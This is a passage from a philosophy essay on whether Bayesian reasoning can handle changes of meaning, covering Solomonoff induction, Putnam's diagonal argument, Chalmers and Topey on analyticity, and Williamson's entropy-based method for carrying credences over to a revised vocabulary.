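Perhaps the problem is that these languages are too small. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that seems to do without a special vocabulary. It first codes all observations as a string of 0s and 1s. The hypotheses are programs that print such strings when run on a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other. The hypothesis space includes every pattern that a program can generate, even grue-like ones, so nobody has to add a predicate later.

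The prior favours short programs. Imagine feeding the machine U random bits, as if by tossing a coin. The chance of feeding it one particular program of length L is 2 to the power −L, so a 10-bit program has a chance of 1 in 1,024. The prior probability that the data begin with the string x is the total for all the programs that make U print x and then perhaps something more:

P_U(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over every minimal program p whose output begins with x

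"Minimal" means that no shorter opening section of p would already have printed x. To predict the next digit, the reasoner conditionalizes. The probability of a 1 after x is P_U(x1)/P_U(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to less than 1. Solomonoff had a way to rescale them.)

Someone still has to choose the universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes several more. But an engineer could build a universal machine on which the second program is shorter. This is Goodman's problem again, with programming languages in place of predicates. It also makes precise Negarestani's complaint, in his Glass Bead essay, that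 simplicity becomes arbitrary when separated from a theoretical context.

Solomonoff's defenders answer with the invariance theorem. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that makes machine U print x. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses a translator program that makes U behave like V, which exists because U can imitate V. Putting the translator in front of V's shortest program for x makes U print x too. The constant c is the length of the translator, which doesn't depend on x.

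Program lengths on the two machines never differ by more than a constant, but the constant can be as large as you like. Suppose program A prints zeros for ever, and program B prints a million zeros and then ones. On a natural machine, let A take 20 bits and B take 60. The prior then favours A over B by a factor of 2 to the power 40, or about a trillion. On a gruesome machine the lengths are swapped, and the prior favours B by the same factor. Both programs correctly predict the first million zeros, so conditionalizing on them leaves each ratio unchanged, and the two priors favour opposite predictions about the next digit. That digit will refute one of the programs, but someone could equally have built a machine that favours a switch after a billion zeros.

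*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains why the theorem is weaker than it sounds. If we fix two machines and let the data grow, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks towards zero. A difference of forty bits, for example, is negligible over a million digits. But if we fix the data and then choose the machines, the difference can be "literally anything". A scientist is always in the second situation, because she has to predict what comes next from a finite amount of data.

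Neth shows, however, that the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors, once rescaled, almost surely converge as data accumulate. "Almost surely" means that any exceptions lie in a set of sequences that has probability zero under the priors themselves. The theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes, so the appraiser can't use it to decide whether to expect green or grue tomorrow.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

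Hilary Putnam published a different objection in 1963. He wanted an inductive method that a computer could carry out and that would eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate, and he proved that no method meets both requirements.

In the simplified version of the proof that Sterkenburg and Neth use, a method is a rule that takes the digits so far and returns a probability that the next digit is 1. Suppose a program can calculate these probabilities. Then we can write a second program that always does the opposite of what the method expects:

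1. Print 0.
2. Run the method on the digits printed so far.
3. If it gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, print 1. Otherwise print 0.
4. Go back to step 2.

The sequence is computable, since we have just written a program for it. Yet from the second digit on, the method never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, so it does no better than guessing.

For c* with one predicate, the probability of a 1 is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The first digit is 0, so the probability of a 1 becomes 1/3 and the program prints 1. The probability is then 2/4, so it prints 0, then 2/5, so it prints 1, then 3/6, so it prints 0. The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A child would notice the pattern within a dozen digits, but c* never predicts it because its probabilities ignore the order of the digits. The prior that Carnap rejected, on which every sequence is equally likely, does even worse. It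 always gives 1/2, so the program prints only zeros.

If we add alternation to the method's list of hypotheses, the improved method is still computable, so it fails on some other sequence.

This result comes from a gap in the prior and doesn't prove that every language leaves something out. The algebra of infinite sequences already contains the proposition that the digits follow the troublesome sequence, but the method gives that proposition a credence of 0, and conditionalization can't raise a credence from 0. A reasoner could therefore have every concept she needs and still be unable to learn the pattern.

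Putnam also suggested a solution, which Carnap took seriously in his reply. A scientist's method can depend on which hypotheses people have proposed so far. If somebody suggests alternation, she starts to consider it, and she can then learn any pattern that somebody proposes. This resembles Shimony's local inquiries, which also leave proposing hypotheses outside the calculation.

### Does it help that Solomonoff's method is not computable?

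Putnam's proof applies only to methods that a computer can carry out, and Solomonoff's is not one of them. To calculate P_U(x) exactly, we would need to know which programs will eventually print x, and no program can work that out in every case. But a computer can approach the true value from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's contribution when it prints x. So perhaps Solomonoff's method catches every computable pattern and is still nearly computable.

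Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that this escape fails. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, P_U(x1)/P_U(x). Each total can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall, so a computer can't approach it steadily from below. If it could, a variant of Putnam's trick would work again, in which a program prints 1s until the method's probability for another 1 is provably above 1/2, then prints a 0, and repeats. The estimates converge to the right value, but the user can never tell how close they are.

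She also has to stop somewhere if she wants a prediction today. If a program decides when to stop, the program and the estimates together make up a computable method, and Putnam's proof applies to it. If no program could make the decision, a computer can't carry out the method.

Some defenders treat Solomonoff's method as an ideal for real systems to approximate. Neth points out that this undercuts their answer about the choice of machine, because the convergence theorem behind it doesn't carry over to approximations that someone can use. The theorem holds for the ideal priors because they agree about which events have probability zero. Two computable approximations may disagree about this, since each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and it may be a different sequence for each. Shared evidence can then drive them further apart.

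In a later paper, Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the ideal gives almost no guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. He recommends accepting that every usable method is biased towards some patterns and thinking carefully about which bias suits the problem.

### Credences that a computer can calculate

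Some philosophers now build computability into Bayesian theory. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that this describes more realistic agents without giving up too much generality. It can also bear on old disputes about the axioms. Some Bayesians allow credences that add up properly over any finite list of alternatives but not over an infinite one. In a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, for example, each ticket has probability 0, yet some ticket is certain to win. Lopez-Wild shows that no such merely finitely additive measure is computable.

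Putnam wanted an inductive logic with probabilities that people could actually work out and a language rich enough for science, which has to include arithmetic. In a framework from 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gave every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so that only empirical claims were uncertain. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can calculate them. If a formula could define them, then a formula could also pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic as those with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

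Gaifman and Snir had seen the difficulty and required definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences, such as "object 7 is green or object 9 is not". Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language that was the purpose of the project. Their proposal relies on what can be proved in arithmetic rather than on what is true. That makes the probabilities definable, but they are still not computable. A program that could calculate them could also separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do for all sentences.

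Nagel objected that nobody has a complete language for science. These results show that even someone who had one could not calculate her credences over all of it. She would have to choose a smaller language or a more limited set of sentences before she could begin to calculate.

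## Can a change of meaning be told apart from a change of mind?

The fixed-meaning objection depends on a difference between changing what a word means and changing your mind about the facts. Without that difference, critics could not say that Bayesian reasoning covers opinions but leaves out meanings. Bayesians rely on it too, because Chalmers's version of conditionalization governs a sentence only while its content stays the same. Anyone who seemed to break the rule could reply that the words had changed their meaning. We would need some way to check that reply, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there was one.

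### Quine's two claims

Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it is true just because of what its words mean, as "All bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. A sentence is synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is, as with "All bachelors are untidy". One possible explanation of the difference is that an observation might make you give up the second sentence but never the first.

Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that evidence doesn't sort sentences in this way. He claimed that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people change their other beliefs drastically enough, and that no statement is immune to revision.

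His reason was that we can only test beliefs in groups. An astronomer can't predict where a planet will appear tonight from a theory of gravity alone, because she also needs beliefs about her telescope, the air and the planet's earlier positions. If the planet appears somewhere else, she may give up the theory, but she may also keep it and decide that the telescope is faulty, that she hallucinated, or even that a law of logic needs amending. Some people had already proposed dropping the law of excluded middle ("either A or not A") to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine asked how that change differed in principle from replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

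Chalmers takes both of Quine's claims to be about what people can rationally do, since they would be trivial if they only described what people actually do. In *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, Topey thinks this reading makes Quine's position absurd. If a rational person could keep or drop any sentence on any evidence, no hypothesis would be better supported than its rivals, yet Quine called belief in Homer's gods a scientific error. Topey reads the claims as only about consistency. There is always some consistent way to keep a sentence, though choosing it may be irrational. Quine later said that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial. On Topey's reading, the real challenge is to say which revisions are changes of meaning without assuming that we already understand meaning.

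H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that one can accept both of Quine's claims and still believe in analytic sentences. People can give up a sentence by admitting that it is false, or by changing or dropping one of the concepts in it. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, we would stop saying that bachelors are unmarried without having learned anything about unmarried men. On this view, an analytic sentence is one that nobody can rationally reject while it keeps its meaning.

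The argument now depends on what "keeps its meaning" means. Quine argued that philosophers can explain meaning, synonymy and definition only in terms of one another. Chalmers is not much troubled by that, because attempts to explain causation or value are circular in a similar way. He takes more seriously the objection that nobody has given a principled way to sort actual cases into changes of meaning and changes of mind.

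### Asking about possible cases

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) proposed a way to find out what a speaker means by a word. To learn what a German speaker means by "Pferd", an investigator describes possible animals to her and asks whether she would apply the word to each. Her dispositions to answer fix the word's intension, which is a function from possible cases to the things the word applies to. The intension of a sentence gives its truth or falsity in each case, so it plays the same role as Romeijn's interpretation function. Carnap held that the notion applied even to a robot, to show that it didn't depend on anything hidden in a mind.

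Chalmers turns this into a test, on which a word has changed its meaning for a speaker if she would now answer differently about some possible case. Suppose we describe a nephrite stone to the appraiser and ask whether it is jade. She says yes before she joins the dealer in reserving "jade" for jadeite and no afterwards, so the meaning has changed. If she had only found out that the stone in her hand was dyed quartz, she would have changed her mind about that stone but still given the same answers about the described cases.

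The test needs three changes. A speaker who miscalculates might be disposed to say that 36 + 27 = 73 whatever case we describe, and the test would then count this as analytic for her. So Chalmers asks what she would say after ideal reasoning. He also asks her to treat each case as a way things might really turn out, so that someone who has never heard of H2O can still say what "water" would apply to if the lakes contained some other liquid. The descriptions must also be detailed enough to settle the answer, or she could change her mind about a case without changing what she means.

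The method still has a gap, because the descriptions themselves use words whose meanings could change. If "nephrite" changed its meaning between Monday and Tuesday, the appraiser's answers might change for that reason alone. Applying the same method to the basic words of the descriptions gives only trivial results. Chalmers concedes that the method is incomplete here and looks for one that assumes less.

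### Fred and the tidy bachelor

His second test uses nothing but credences. For a fully rational person who learns E and nothing more, and for whom the content of the sentence S stays the same,

Cr_new(S) = Cr_old(S | E)

Chalmers gives the example of a man called Fred, who says "All bachelors are untidy". Fred then gets evidence of a tidy, unmarried man of 25, and replies that the man is no bachelor because bachelors must be over 30. Did Fred mean that all along, or has he just changed the meaning of "bachelor" to avoid giving up his sentence?

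Suppose that before this happened, Fred called any unmarried man a bachelor, and that his credences in two propositions and one sentence were as follows:

| | Before E | Before, given E | After E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition: all unmarried men are untidy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Proposition: all unmarried men over 30 are untidy | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sentence: "All bachelors are untidy" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

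The 0.10 isn't zero because the evidence might mislead him. For example, the man's mother might have just come round to clean. Fred's credences in both propositions change as conditionalization requires. His credence in the sentence should have dropped to 0.10 but didn't, because the sentence expressed the first proposition before he got the evidence and the second afterwards.

If Fred had always restricted "bachelor" to men over 30, the third row would have matched the second. He would have gone from 0.98 to 0.90 in line with the rule, and we would conclude that he had used the word oddly from the start. Chalmers calls a judgement prefigured when it matches the earlier conditional credence and postfigured when it doesn't.

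If a judgement is postfigured, either Fred was less than fully rational or the content of his sentence changed. Chalmers can answer Quine without deciding which, since it's no surprise that irrational people can hold on to any sentence they like. But anyone applying the test to a real person does need to decide, and the credence in one sentence isn't enough, because a Fred who just hates losing arguments will also stay at 0.90. His later judgements would help. If he meets an untidy man of 25 the following week and counts him as another untidy bachelor, he was avoiding the evidence rather than using "bachelor" in a new sense.

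The rule can also hold by luck when a meaning has changed. In Topey's example, "equilateral" comes to mean equiangular. The sentence "In Euclidean geometry, all equilateral triangles are equiangular" has a credence of 1 both before and after the change. Other sentences again reveal the change, since "every rhombus is equilateral" used to be true and is now false. So a rational person's breach of the rule is enough to show that a meaning has changed, but a meaning can change without one.

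### What becomes of Quine's claims

A person could hold every sentence true come what may, without being irrational or changing what any sentence means, only if her credence in every sentence stayed high given any evidence. Fred's credence of 0.10 does not meet this condition.

The claim about revision is harder to dismiss. In his lecture notes *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, Chalmers discusses Hilary Putnam's example of "All cats are animals", in which we discover that the furry creatures in our houses are robots controlled from Mars. Most of us would already give the sentence a low credence if we supposed this now. Rejecting it after the discovery would then be an ordinary change of mind, and the sentence was never analytic. To show that every sentence is like this, Quine would need, for each one, some evidence that would make a rational person's credence in it low.

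Chalmers proposes a sentence that may have no such evidence against it. Let D be a complete description of a possible situation, including all the evidence the person has in it, and let S be something this evidence strongly supports, so that Cr(S | D) is, say, 0.98. The sentence is "either D is false or S is true". Suppose she learns E. If D rules E out, D is false and her credence in the sentence is 1. If D includes E, her credence is a weighted average of 1, for the possibilities where D is false, and 0.98, for those where D is true. In both cases it is at least 0.98.

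Topey answers that the proof begs the question by assuming that logical truths have a credence of 1 and keep it. Many followers of Quine think that evidence could one day give us reason to change our logic. Their view is consistent, but it requires them to reject the ordinary probability axioms for sentences, which give every logical truth a credence of 1. Topey adds that even Quine's opponents should be wary of giving sentences permanent certainty, because "or" and "not" could change their meanings too. *Quinean Updates* (2018) argues that Quine's claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with Bayesianism.

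### Does the evidence have to keep its meaning?

The rule mentions two sentences, S and E, but sets a condition only on the content of S. If E could change its meaning between the two times, the comparison would be worthless. Chalmers replies that Fred gets his evidence by meeting a man and seeing his flat, and doesn't normally learn the sentence E. Fred's earlier credence must have been conditional on the same evidence he later got, however he would have put it into words.

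Topey accepts this, since Quine's followers also have to make sense of supposing that an experiment will turn out one way or another. The test works for the example of tidy flats, but less well when a person needs a new concept even to suppose the evidence. An eighteenth-century chemist who had never thought of oxygen could not ask himself how likely phlogiston would be if a sample contained oxygen. He might have had a credence in phlogiston conditional on what he would see in the flask, but people don't have such credences for every experience they could have, and the test gives no result when the earlier credence is missing. In his notes, Chalmers lists this among the objections. He can avoid it by idealizing the person further, but then the test describes someone who already has a response ready for each possible course of experience, much like the holder of Howson's prior.

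A third possible explanation for a breach is that the person started again with new priors. Chalmers says we can exclude such cases as long as we can distinguish them from the rest. Topey thinks Quine would call it irrational to start again without a reason, because Quine counted continuity with earlier beliefs as a virtue. That is fair for someone who resets her credences on a whim, but modest Bayesians of Shimony's kind allow new priors whenever a new inquiry begins. On their view, a rational person could break the rule while meaning exactly what she meant before, so they can use Chalmers's test only within a single inquiry.

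### When evidence is a reason to change a meaning

Topey's main objection concerns the way Fred supposes things. Chalmers's argument requires cases in which a fully rational person breaks the rule because a meaning has changed. Topey argues that there are none, because changing what a word means can itself be rational or irrational. If Fred had saved his sentence by making it mean that Jupiter is larger than Mercury, he would clearly have made some sort of mistake.

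Suppose, then, that a person's evidence determines what each of her sentences ought to mean. Let exp(S, p, X) be 1 if S ought to express the proposition p on total evidence X, and 0 otherwise. Her credence in S given E is then

Cr(S | E) = sum of exp(S, p, X) × Cr(p | E), over every proposition p that S might express

X could be the evidence she has now, or that evidence together with E, which she is only supposing. If X is Fred's present evidence, "bachelor" keeps its old meaning while he supposes that he has met the tidy man, and the formula gives 1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.90 = 0.10. If X includes E, and meeting such a man is a good reason to restrict the word to men over 30, the formula gives 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, so his credence of 0.90 after the meeting follows the rule. If meeting the man is not a good reason, Fred was irrational to change the meaning, so in neither case has he rationally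 broken the rule.

Topey favours including E and gives an example. If several thousand English speakers told you that not all vixens are foxes, you would have to conclude that you had been using "vixen" differently from everyone else, and you would stop asserting "All vixens are foxes". It would be strange to have to reject the sentence on getting this evidence but accept it when merely supposing you had got it.

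An old riddle asks how many legs a dog has if you call its tail a leg. People who answer "four" keep their present meaning of "leg" while they suppose, and people who answer "five" let the supposition change it. We can do either, and disputes about the right formula for conditional credence seem to me to be partly about which one we have been asked to do. Chalmers's test requires Fred to keep his present meaning while he supposes E. That assumes he can tell keeping a meaning from changing it, so the test won't compel a determined follower of Quine to accept the distinction. It is still useful to everyone who already accepts the distinction, including the critics who press the fixed-meaning objection.

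Topey's version also has a drawback, because Fred must know, before he gets any evidence, whether and how each possible piece of it would give him reason to change his vocabulary. Romeijn's modeller had to foresee each way a sentence about Alice and Bob might shift, but here the person herself has to foresee every justified change in every word she uses. Lakatos's complaint, however, was about changes that nobody foresaw.

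### Deferring to other speakers

The vixen example leads to a more direct problem for Chalmers. In *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, Heck imagines finding out that most people reject "All bachelors are unmarried". When you ask them why, they say that a bachelor is any man, married or unmarried, who isn't in an exclusive relationship, and dictionaries give the same definition. You would then reasonably reject the sentence, but you can foresee this now. Your credence in the sentence may be 0.99 today but only 0.02 given that evidence, and if the evidence arrives you will move to 0.02, as the rule requires.

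Chalmers's test therefore gives no sign that your meaning has changed, although it seems obvious that you have started to use "bachelor" in a new way. The test can't exclude the evidence just because it is about language. Heck points out that we would not need the test if we already knew which facts fix meanings.

Chalmers can answer this objection with what he calls deferential concepts. A person's concept is deferential if they use the word with the standing intention of meaning whatever their community means by it. Part of what "bachelor" means for such a person is something like "what others call a bachelor", and that part stays the same when they discover how others talk. Chalmers contrasts this with his own use of "and", which he would not give up if other people used the word differently.

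Heck doubts that many words are like "and". Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh until a doctor corrects him, because arthritis affects only joints. The patient defers to the doctor. Someone who knows the dictionary definition would also defer if it turned out that doctors applied the word more broadly. If people defer this much about almost every word, very few sentences will be analytic by Chalmers's test, and we will learn from analysis only that knowledge is whatever other people call "knowledge".

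Deference gives a Bayesian a good answer to the fixed-meaning objection for one kind of meaning revision, in which a person learns how others use a word and adjusts her own use. She can have credences about their usage and conditionalize on what she hears. This answer doesn't cover the people who change the usage first, because they have nobody to defer to yet.

### How much "fully rational" leaves open

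Chalmers assumes a notion of rationality, which he thinks is tied to meaning, and doesn't claim to define meaning in wholly independent terms. Someone who accepts A and "if A then B", and later rejects B while still accepting the other two, has either been irrational or changed what one of the sentences means. If we can judge whether the person has been rational in such cases, we can use that judgment to detect changes of meaning.

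In hard cases, judging what is rational may take as much argument as judging whether a meaning has changed. Heck gives the example of "Marriage is the union of one man and one woman". Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary defined marriage as a legal union of a man and a woman for life, and the sentence would then have looked about as analytic as "All bachelors are unmarried". Did people who later accepted same-sex marriage change the meaning of the word, or did they correct a mistake about an institution? To apply Chalmers's test, we would ask what an ideally rational Webster would have said if he had known everything that has happened since. We would first have to settle moral and political questions that conditionalization doesn't settle. Heck thinks that the word has always denoted the same institution and that opinions about the institution have changed.

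Even where the test gives a clear result, it doesn't distinguish good changes of meaning from bad ones. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of a body beyond Neptune about as large as Pluto. Imagine an astronomer who would have said a year earlier that such a discovery would bring the number of planets to ten. When the news comes, she decides that neither body belongs with the other planets and says that there are eight. Her earlier credence in "There are eight planets", conditional on the discovery, was perhaps 0.05, and her credence in it is now 0.95. Formally she has done what Fred did, but she may have had a good reason for her new concept, while he seems to have wanted only to keep talking as before.

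As Topey notes, Chalmers agrees that there are important questions about what words ought to mean, but regards them as practical questions whose answers depend on our purposes and values. On this view, Fred can be faultless as a believer and still have made a foolish choice of words. Quine rejected any sharp line between practical and theoretical reasons, and on his view a poor choice of concept is already a fault in how someone responds to evidence. A Bayesian who sides with Chalmers can say that the theory was only meant to cover belief, but one who sides with Quine has to explain what made the astronomer's change better than Fred's. *A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts* argues that the general approach behind Chalmers's test has no adequate explanation of why a change of meaning can be rational. It proposes looking at the goal people pursue in using the term, which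 Fred's credences before and after the change don't include.

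## How should degrees of belief carry over to a changed vocabulary?

The astronomer who takes Pluto off her list of planets formed her opinions using the old meaning of "planet". Whether or not she had good reasons for redefining the word, she now needs credences in sentences that use the new meaning, and she would be foolish to ignore her old credences in setting them. In *Bayesianism and Language Change* (2003), Jon Williamson, who holds that a vocabulary itself carries knowledge, gives a method for carrying credences over from an old language to a new one. The method applies to languages built from a finite stock of simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not".

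The idea behind it is conservativity: someone who changes her language should move her credences no further than her knowledge forces her to.

### The method in six steps

Let p be the old credences. A state is a description that specifies whether each simple sentence in a given language is true.

1. If an old word has a new meaning, give the new meaning its own symbol, so that "planet" becomes two words, planet-old and planet-new.
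2. Put the old and new terms together in one bridge language.
3. Write down K, everything the agent knows about how the old terms relate to the new ones.
4. Among the credences over old states that K permits, choose the set q that is closest to p.
5. Extend q to the whole bridge language, spreading credence as evenly as K and q allow.
6. Add up the results for each state of the new language and discard the old terms.

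Step 4 measures distance by cross entropy:

D(q, p) = sum of q(s) × log(q(s)/p(s)), over every old state s

This is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Step 5 measures evenness by entropy. It chooses the credences r over bridge states that have the largest value of

H(r) = −(sum of r(t) × log r(t)), over every bridge state t

Step 6 is then a sum:

Cr_new(n) = sum of r(t), over every bridge state t that includes the new state n

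The arithmetic is easier than it looks when K contains only plain statements and no probabilities. Let p(K) be the old credence in the states that K leaves possible, and let p_K be the old credences after conditionalizing on those states. For any q that gives the excluded states zero,

D(q, p) = D(q, p_K) + log(1/p(K))

The last term does not depend on q, so the closest q is p_K. Step 4 is therefore ordinary conditionalization, and step 5 divides the credence of each surviving old state equally among the bridge states that K permits within it.

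### Two names for one stone

Suppose a trainee gem dealer has learned the words "peridot" and "chrysolite" but doesn't know how they are related. She assigns probability 0.4 to a certain green stone being both, 0.2 to it being only peridot, 0.2 to it being only chrysolite, and 0.2 to it being neither. She then learns the term "gem olivine", and that a stone is gem olivine if and only if it is peridot, and also if and only if it is chrysolite.

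K rules out a stone that is peridot but not gem olivine, or gem olivine but not peridot. The two remaining states, both and neither, had credences of 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives 2/3 for both and 1/3 for neither. So her credence in gem olivine is 2/3, and her credence in peridot rises from 0.6 to 2/3.

It is not obvious that this is the conservative answer. She started with 0.6 in peridot and 0.6 in chrysolite. If she now gave 0.6 to both and 0.4 to neither, she would satisfy K and leave her credence in each word exactly where it was. Cross entropy, here with natural logarithms, narrowly favours the other answer:

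| Both | Neither | Credence in peridot | Distance from old credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.511 |
| 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.521 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.570 |

The preferred answer preserves the two-to-one ratio between "both" and "neither", and the next-best answer preserves the credence in each simple sentence. A Bayesian can justify preferring the ratio, because the trainee has in effect learned that a stone is peridot if and only if it is chrysolite. That proposition was already in her algebra, and conditionalizing on it gives 2/3. But then the new word played no part in the change in her credence, which would have been the same whatever she called the stones.

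### One word for two stones

Splitting a term is harder. Suppose the colleague who never learned to distinguish jadeite from nephrite has a credence of 0.6 that a stone is jade. He now learns that a stone is jade if and only if it is jadeite or nephrite. K excludes neither of his old states, so his credence that the stone is jade stays at 0.6, and step 5 must determine how to divide it between jadeite and nephrite.

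If he doesn't know whether a single stone can be both jadeite and nephrite, it could be jade in three ways: jadeite only, nephrite only, or both. Each gets 0.2, so his credence in jadeite is 0.4. If he knows that no stone can be both, only two ways remain, and his credence in jadeite is 0.3.

His final credences also depend on when he learns about the exclusion, and they shouldn't. If he knows about it when he changes his vocabulary, his credence that the stone is jade stays at 0.6. If he learns about it an hour later, he conditionalizes. His credence in "both" drops from 0.2 to 0, the remaining credences add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives 0.25 for jadeite, 0.25 for nephrite and 0.5 for no jade. His credence that the stone is jade is then only 0.5, although he has learned the same facts. To avoid this, he would have to know in advance which facts to treat as links between words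 and which to treat as evidence, and Quine's followers doubt that anyone can sort facts that way.

Maximum entropy causes trouble because the probability it assigns can depend on how a claim is expressed. *Measure Selection* (2013) distinguishes two requirements for rules of this kind. Maximum entropy satisfies language independence, which requires that adding irrelevant words make no difference. For example, adding "quarter" to a vocabulary for describing a coin toss doesn't change the probability of heads. But maximum entropy fails representation independence, which requires the same answer when someone replaces a simple term with a formula in a richer language. With no other information, it assigns 1/2 to a single term A but 3/4 to "A1 or A2", which is true in three of the four combinations of truth values.

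Williamson's method reduces the problem because it fixes the total for jade in step 4, before maximum entropy is applied. The colleague's degree of belief in jade therefore stays at 0.6 instead of jumping to 3/4. Only the division of that 0.6 among the kinds of jade is arbitrary, but the division may be what he wants to know. For example, if his new vocabulary had separate words for green jadeite and other jadeite, with nephrite as the third exclusive kind, jadeite would get 0.4 in total and nephrite 0.2.

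Discarding the old terms in step 6 can also destroy information. Suppose an appraiser gives 0.5 to jadeite and 0.1 to nephrite, then spends a year in a shop where people say only "jade". Her credence in jade is 0.6. If she later uses the method to divide jade into jadeite and nephrite again, she gets 0.3 for each. She could avoid the loss by remembering her old credences, which means keeping the bridge language, but an agent who never discards a term will keep obsolete ones like "phlogiston" forever.

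### When the link is a probability

The colleague may learn something less definite, for example that a stone in this shop has a three-in-four chance of being nephrite if it is jade. This constrains his credences but rules out no possibilities, so he has no proposition in the bridge language to conditionalize on. He can still update by minimizing cross entropy, which gives him a credence of 0.45 in nephrite and 0.15 in jadeite.

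Caticha (2007) argues in *Information and Entropy* that relative entropy, another name for the cross entropy used here, is the only acceptable tool for updating, and that Bayes' rule and maximum entropy are both special cases of it. If so, Bayesians can adopt Williamson's method without adding anything foreign to their theory.

An example with a die shows why others disagree. Someone who thinks the die is fair learns that its expected score, the average over a very long run, is 5. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (Yu, 2025) describes two ways to update on this information. Maximum entropy gives the faces 1 to 6 probabilities of about 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.48. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached the same numbers by conditionalizing in a larger space. He considered very long sequences of rolls, all equally probable, kept only those whose average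 is close to 5, and counted how often each face comes up in them.

In 1971 Friedman and Shimony found an awkward consequence of maximum entropy. A Bayesian's credence in each face of the die before she gets any evidence must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Her initial credence in each face is 1/6, so each average must be 1/6 too. But whenever maximum entropy moves the expected score away from 3.5, it gives faces 1 and 6 a higher average probability than faces 3 and 4. With an expected score of 5, those averages are 0.25 and 0.10. A score of 2 shifts probability towards the low faces instead, but the average for faces 1 and 6 is still higher. Since these biases can't cancel out, she must have given a probability of 1 to the evidence leaving the expected score at 3.5.

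Yu argues against Skyrms's critics that the result is either harmless, because in an infinite space an event with probability 1 can still fail to happen, or a problem for every way of enlarging a probability space. In that second case, conditionalization can't take in information from outside the original space. The dispute doesn't affect the examples of peridot and jade, where K contained only plain statements, but it matters for an agent who knows only roughly how her old and new words match up, which must be the usual case in science.

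### Kuhn and the two masses

All of this assumes there is a bridge language to write K in. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the best-known reason to doubt it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described long periods of research within a shared framework, or paradigm, and occasional revolutions in which one paradigm replaces another. He held that the paradigms before and after a revolution are incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no neutral vocabulary in which to state both and compare them point by point.

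Mass was one of Kuhn's examples. Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's is convertible with energy, and Kuhn denied that they were the same quantity even at low speeds, where measurements of the two agree. He later allowed that a scientist can in principle translate a rival theory, but he thought translating it falls short of coming to think in its language.

John Earman, a philosopher of physics, replied in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that people can usually build a common language for the theories they want to compare. For example, the two theories of mass both predict the path of an electron in a magnetic field. At 87 per cent of the speed of light, the electron's circle is about twice as wide as Newton's formulas imply, and a physicist can describe and measure that circle without deciding what "mass" means.

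*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) takes a similar line. It treats a paradigm shift as a redistribution of credence that leaves the old model with almost none, and argues that incommensurability matters less on this view because scientists can compare models "as probabilistic structures" whatever their vocabulary. This argument holds as long as the models assign probabilities to the same observations under the same descriptions. A determined follower of Kuhn will deny that they do, since Kuhn thought a revolution can change the language of observation as well. That denial is hard to believe for electron tracks. But by comparing predictions, the physicist learns only which theory is doing better, not what happens to her old beliefs about mass.

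### Who supplies the links?

Suppose that in 1904 our physicist was nearly certain that a body's mass doesn't change with its speed and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. A few years later she accepts Einstein's theory, which contains two quantities that she could match with the old word "mass". One is rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, and the other is relativistic mass, which grows with speed and is about twice the rest mass at 87 per cent of the speed of light.

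If K equates the old mass with rest mass, she keeps the claim about speed and has to give up the simple formula for momentum, whereas equating it with relativistic mass lets her keep the formula but not the claim about speed. Williamson's method works equally well with either link, but the resulting credences are opposite. She could also decide that the old word never referred to a single quantity, in which case K contains no equation and the method has little information for setting her new credences.

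The method's main weakness is that most of what a reflective person does when she revises a concept happens before step 4. To know which link to write down, the physicist has to understand the new theory, see which roles of the old concept of mass each new quantity takes over, and judge which of those roles mattered.

A defender can reply that conditionalization also needs an input, and no one considers it a flaw that the evidence comes from outside Bayes' theorem. But the physicist gets K by thinking rather than by observation, and a complete theory of rational thought should cover that thinking. The defender might also let the physicist spread credence over several candidate links, say 0.7 on rest mass and 0.3 on relativistic mass. She would still need a basis for those numbers, and if the choice between links is partly a decision about how to talk, they aren't credences in any fact.

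### Earman: reasons without a rule

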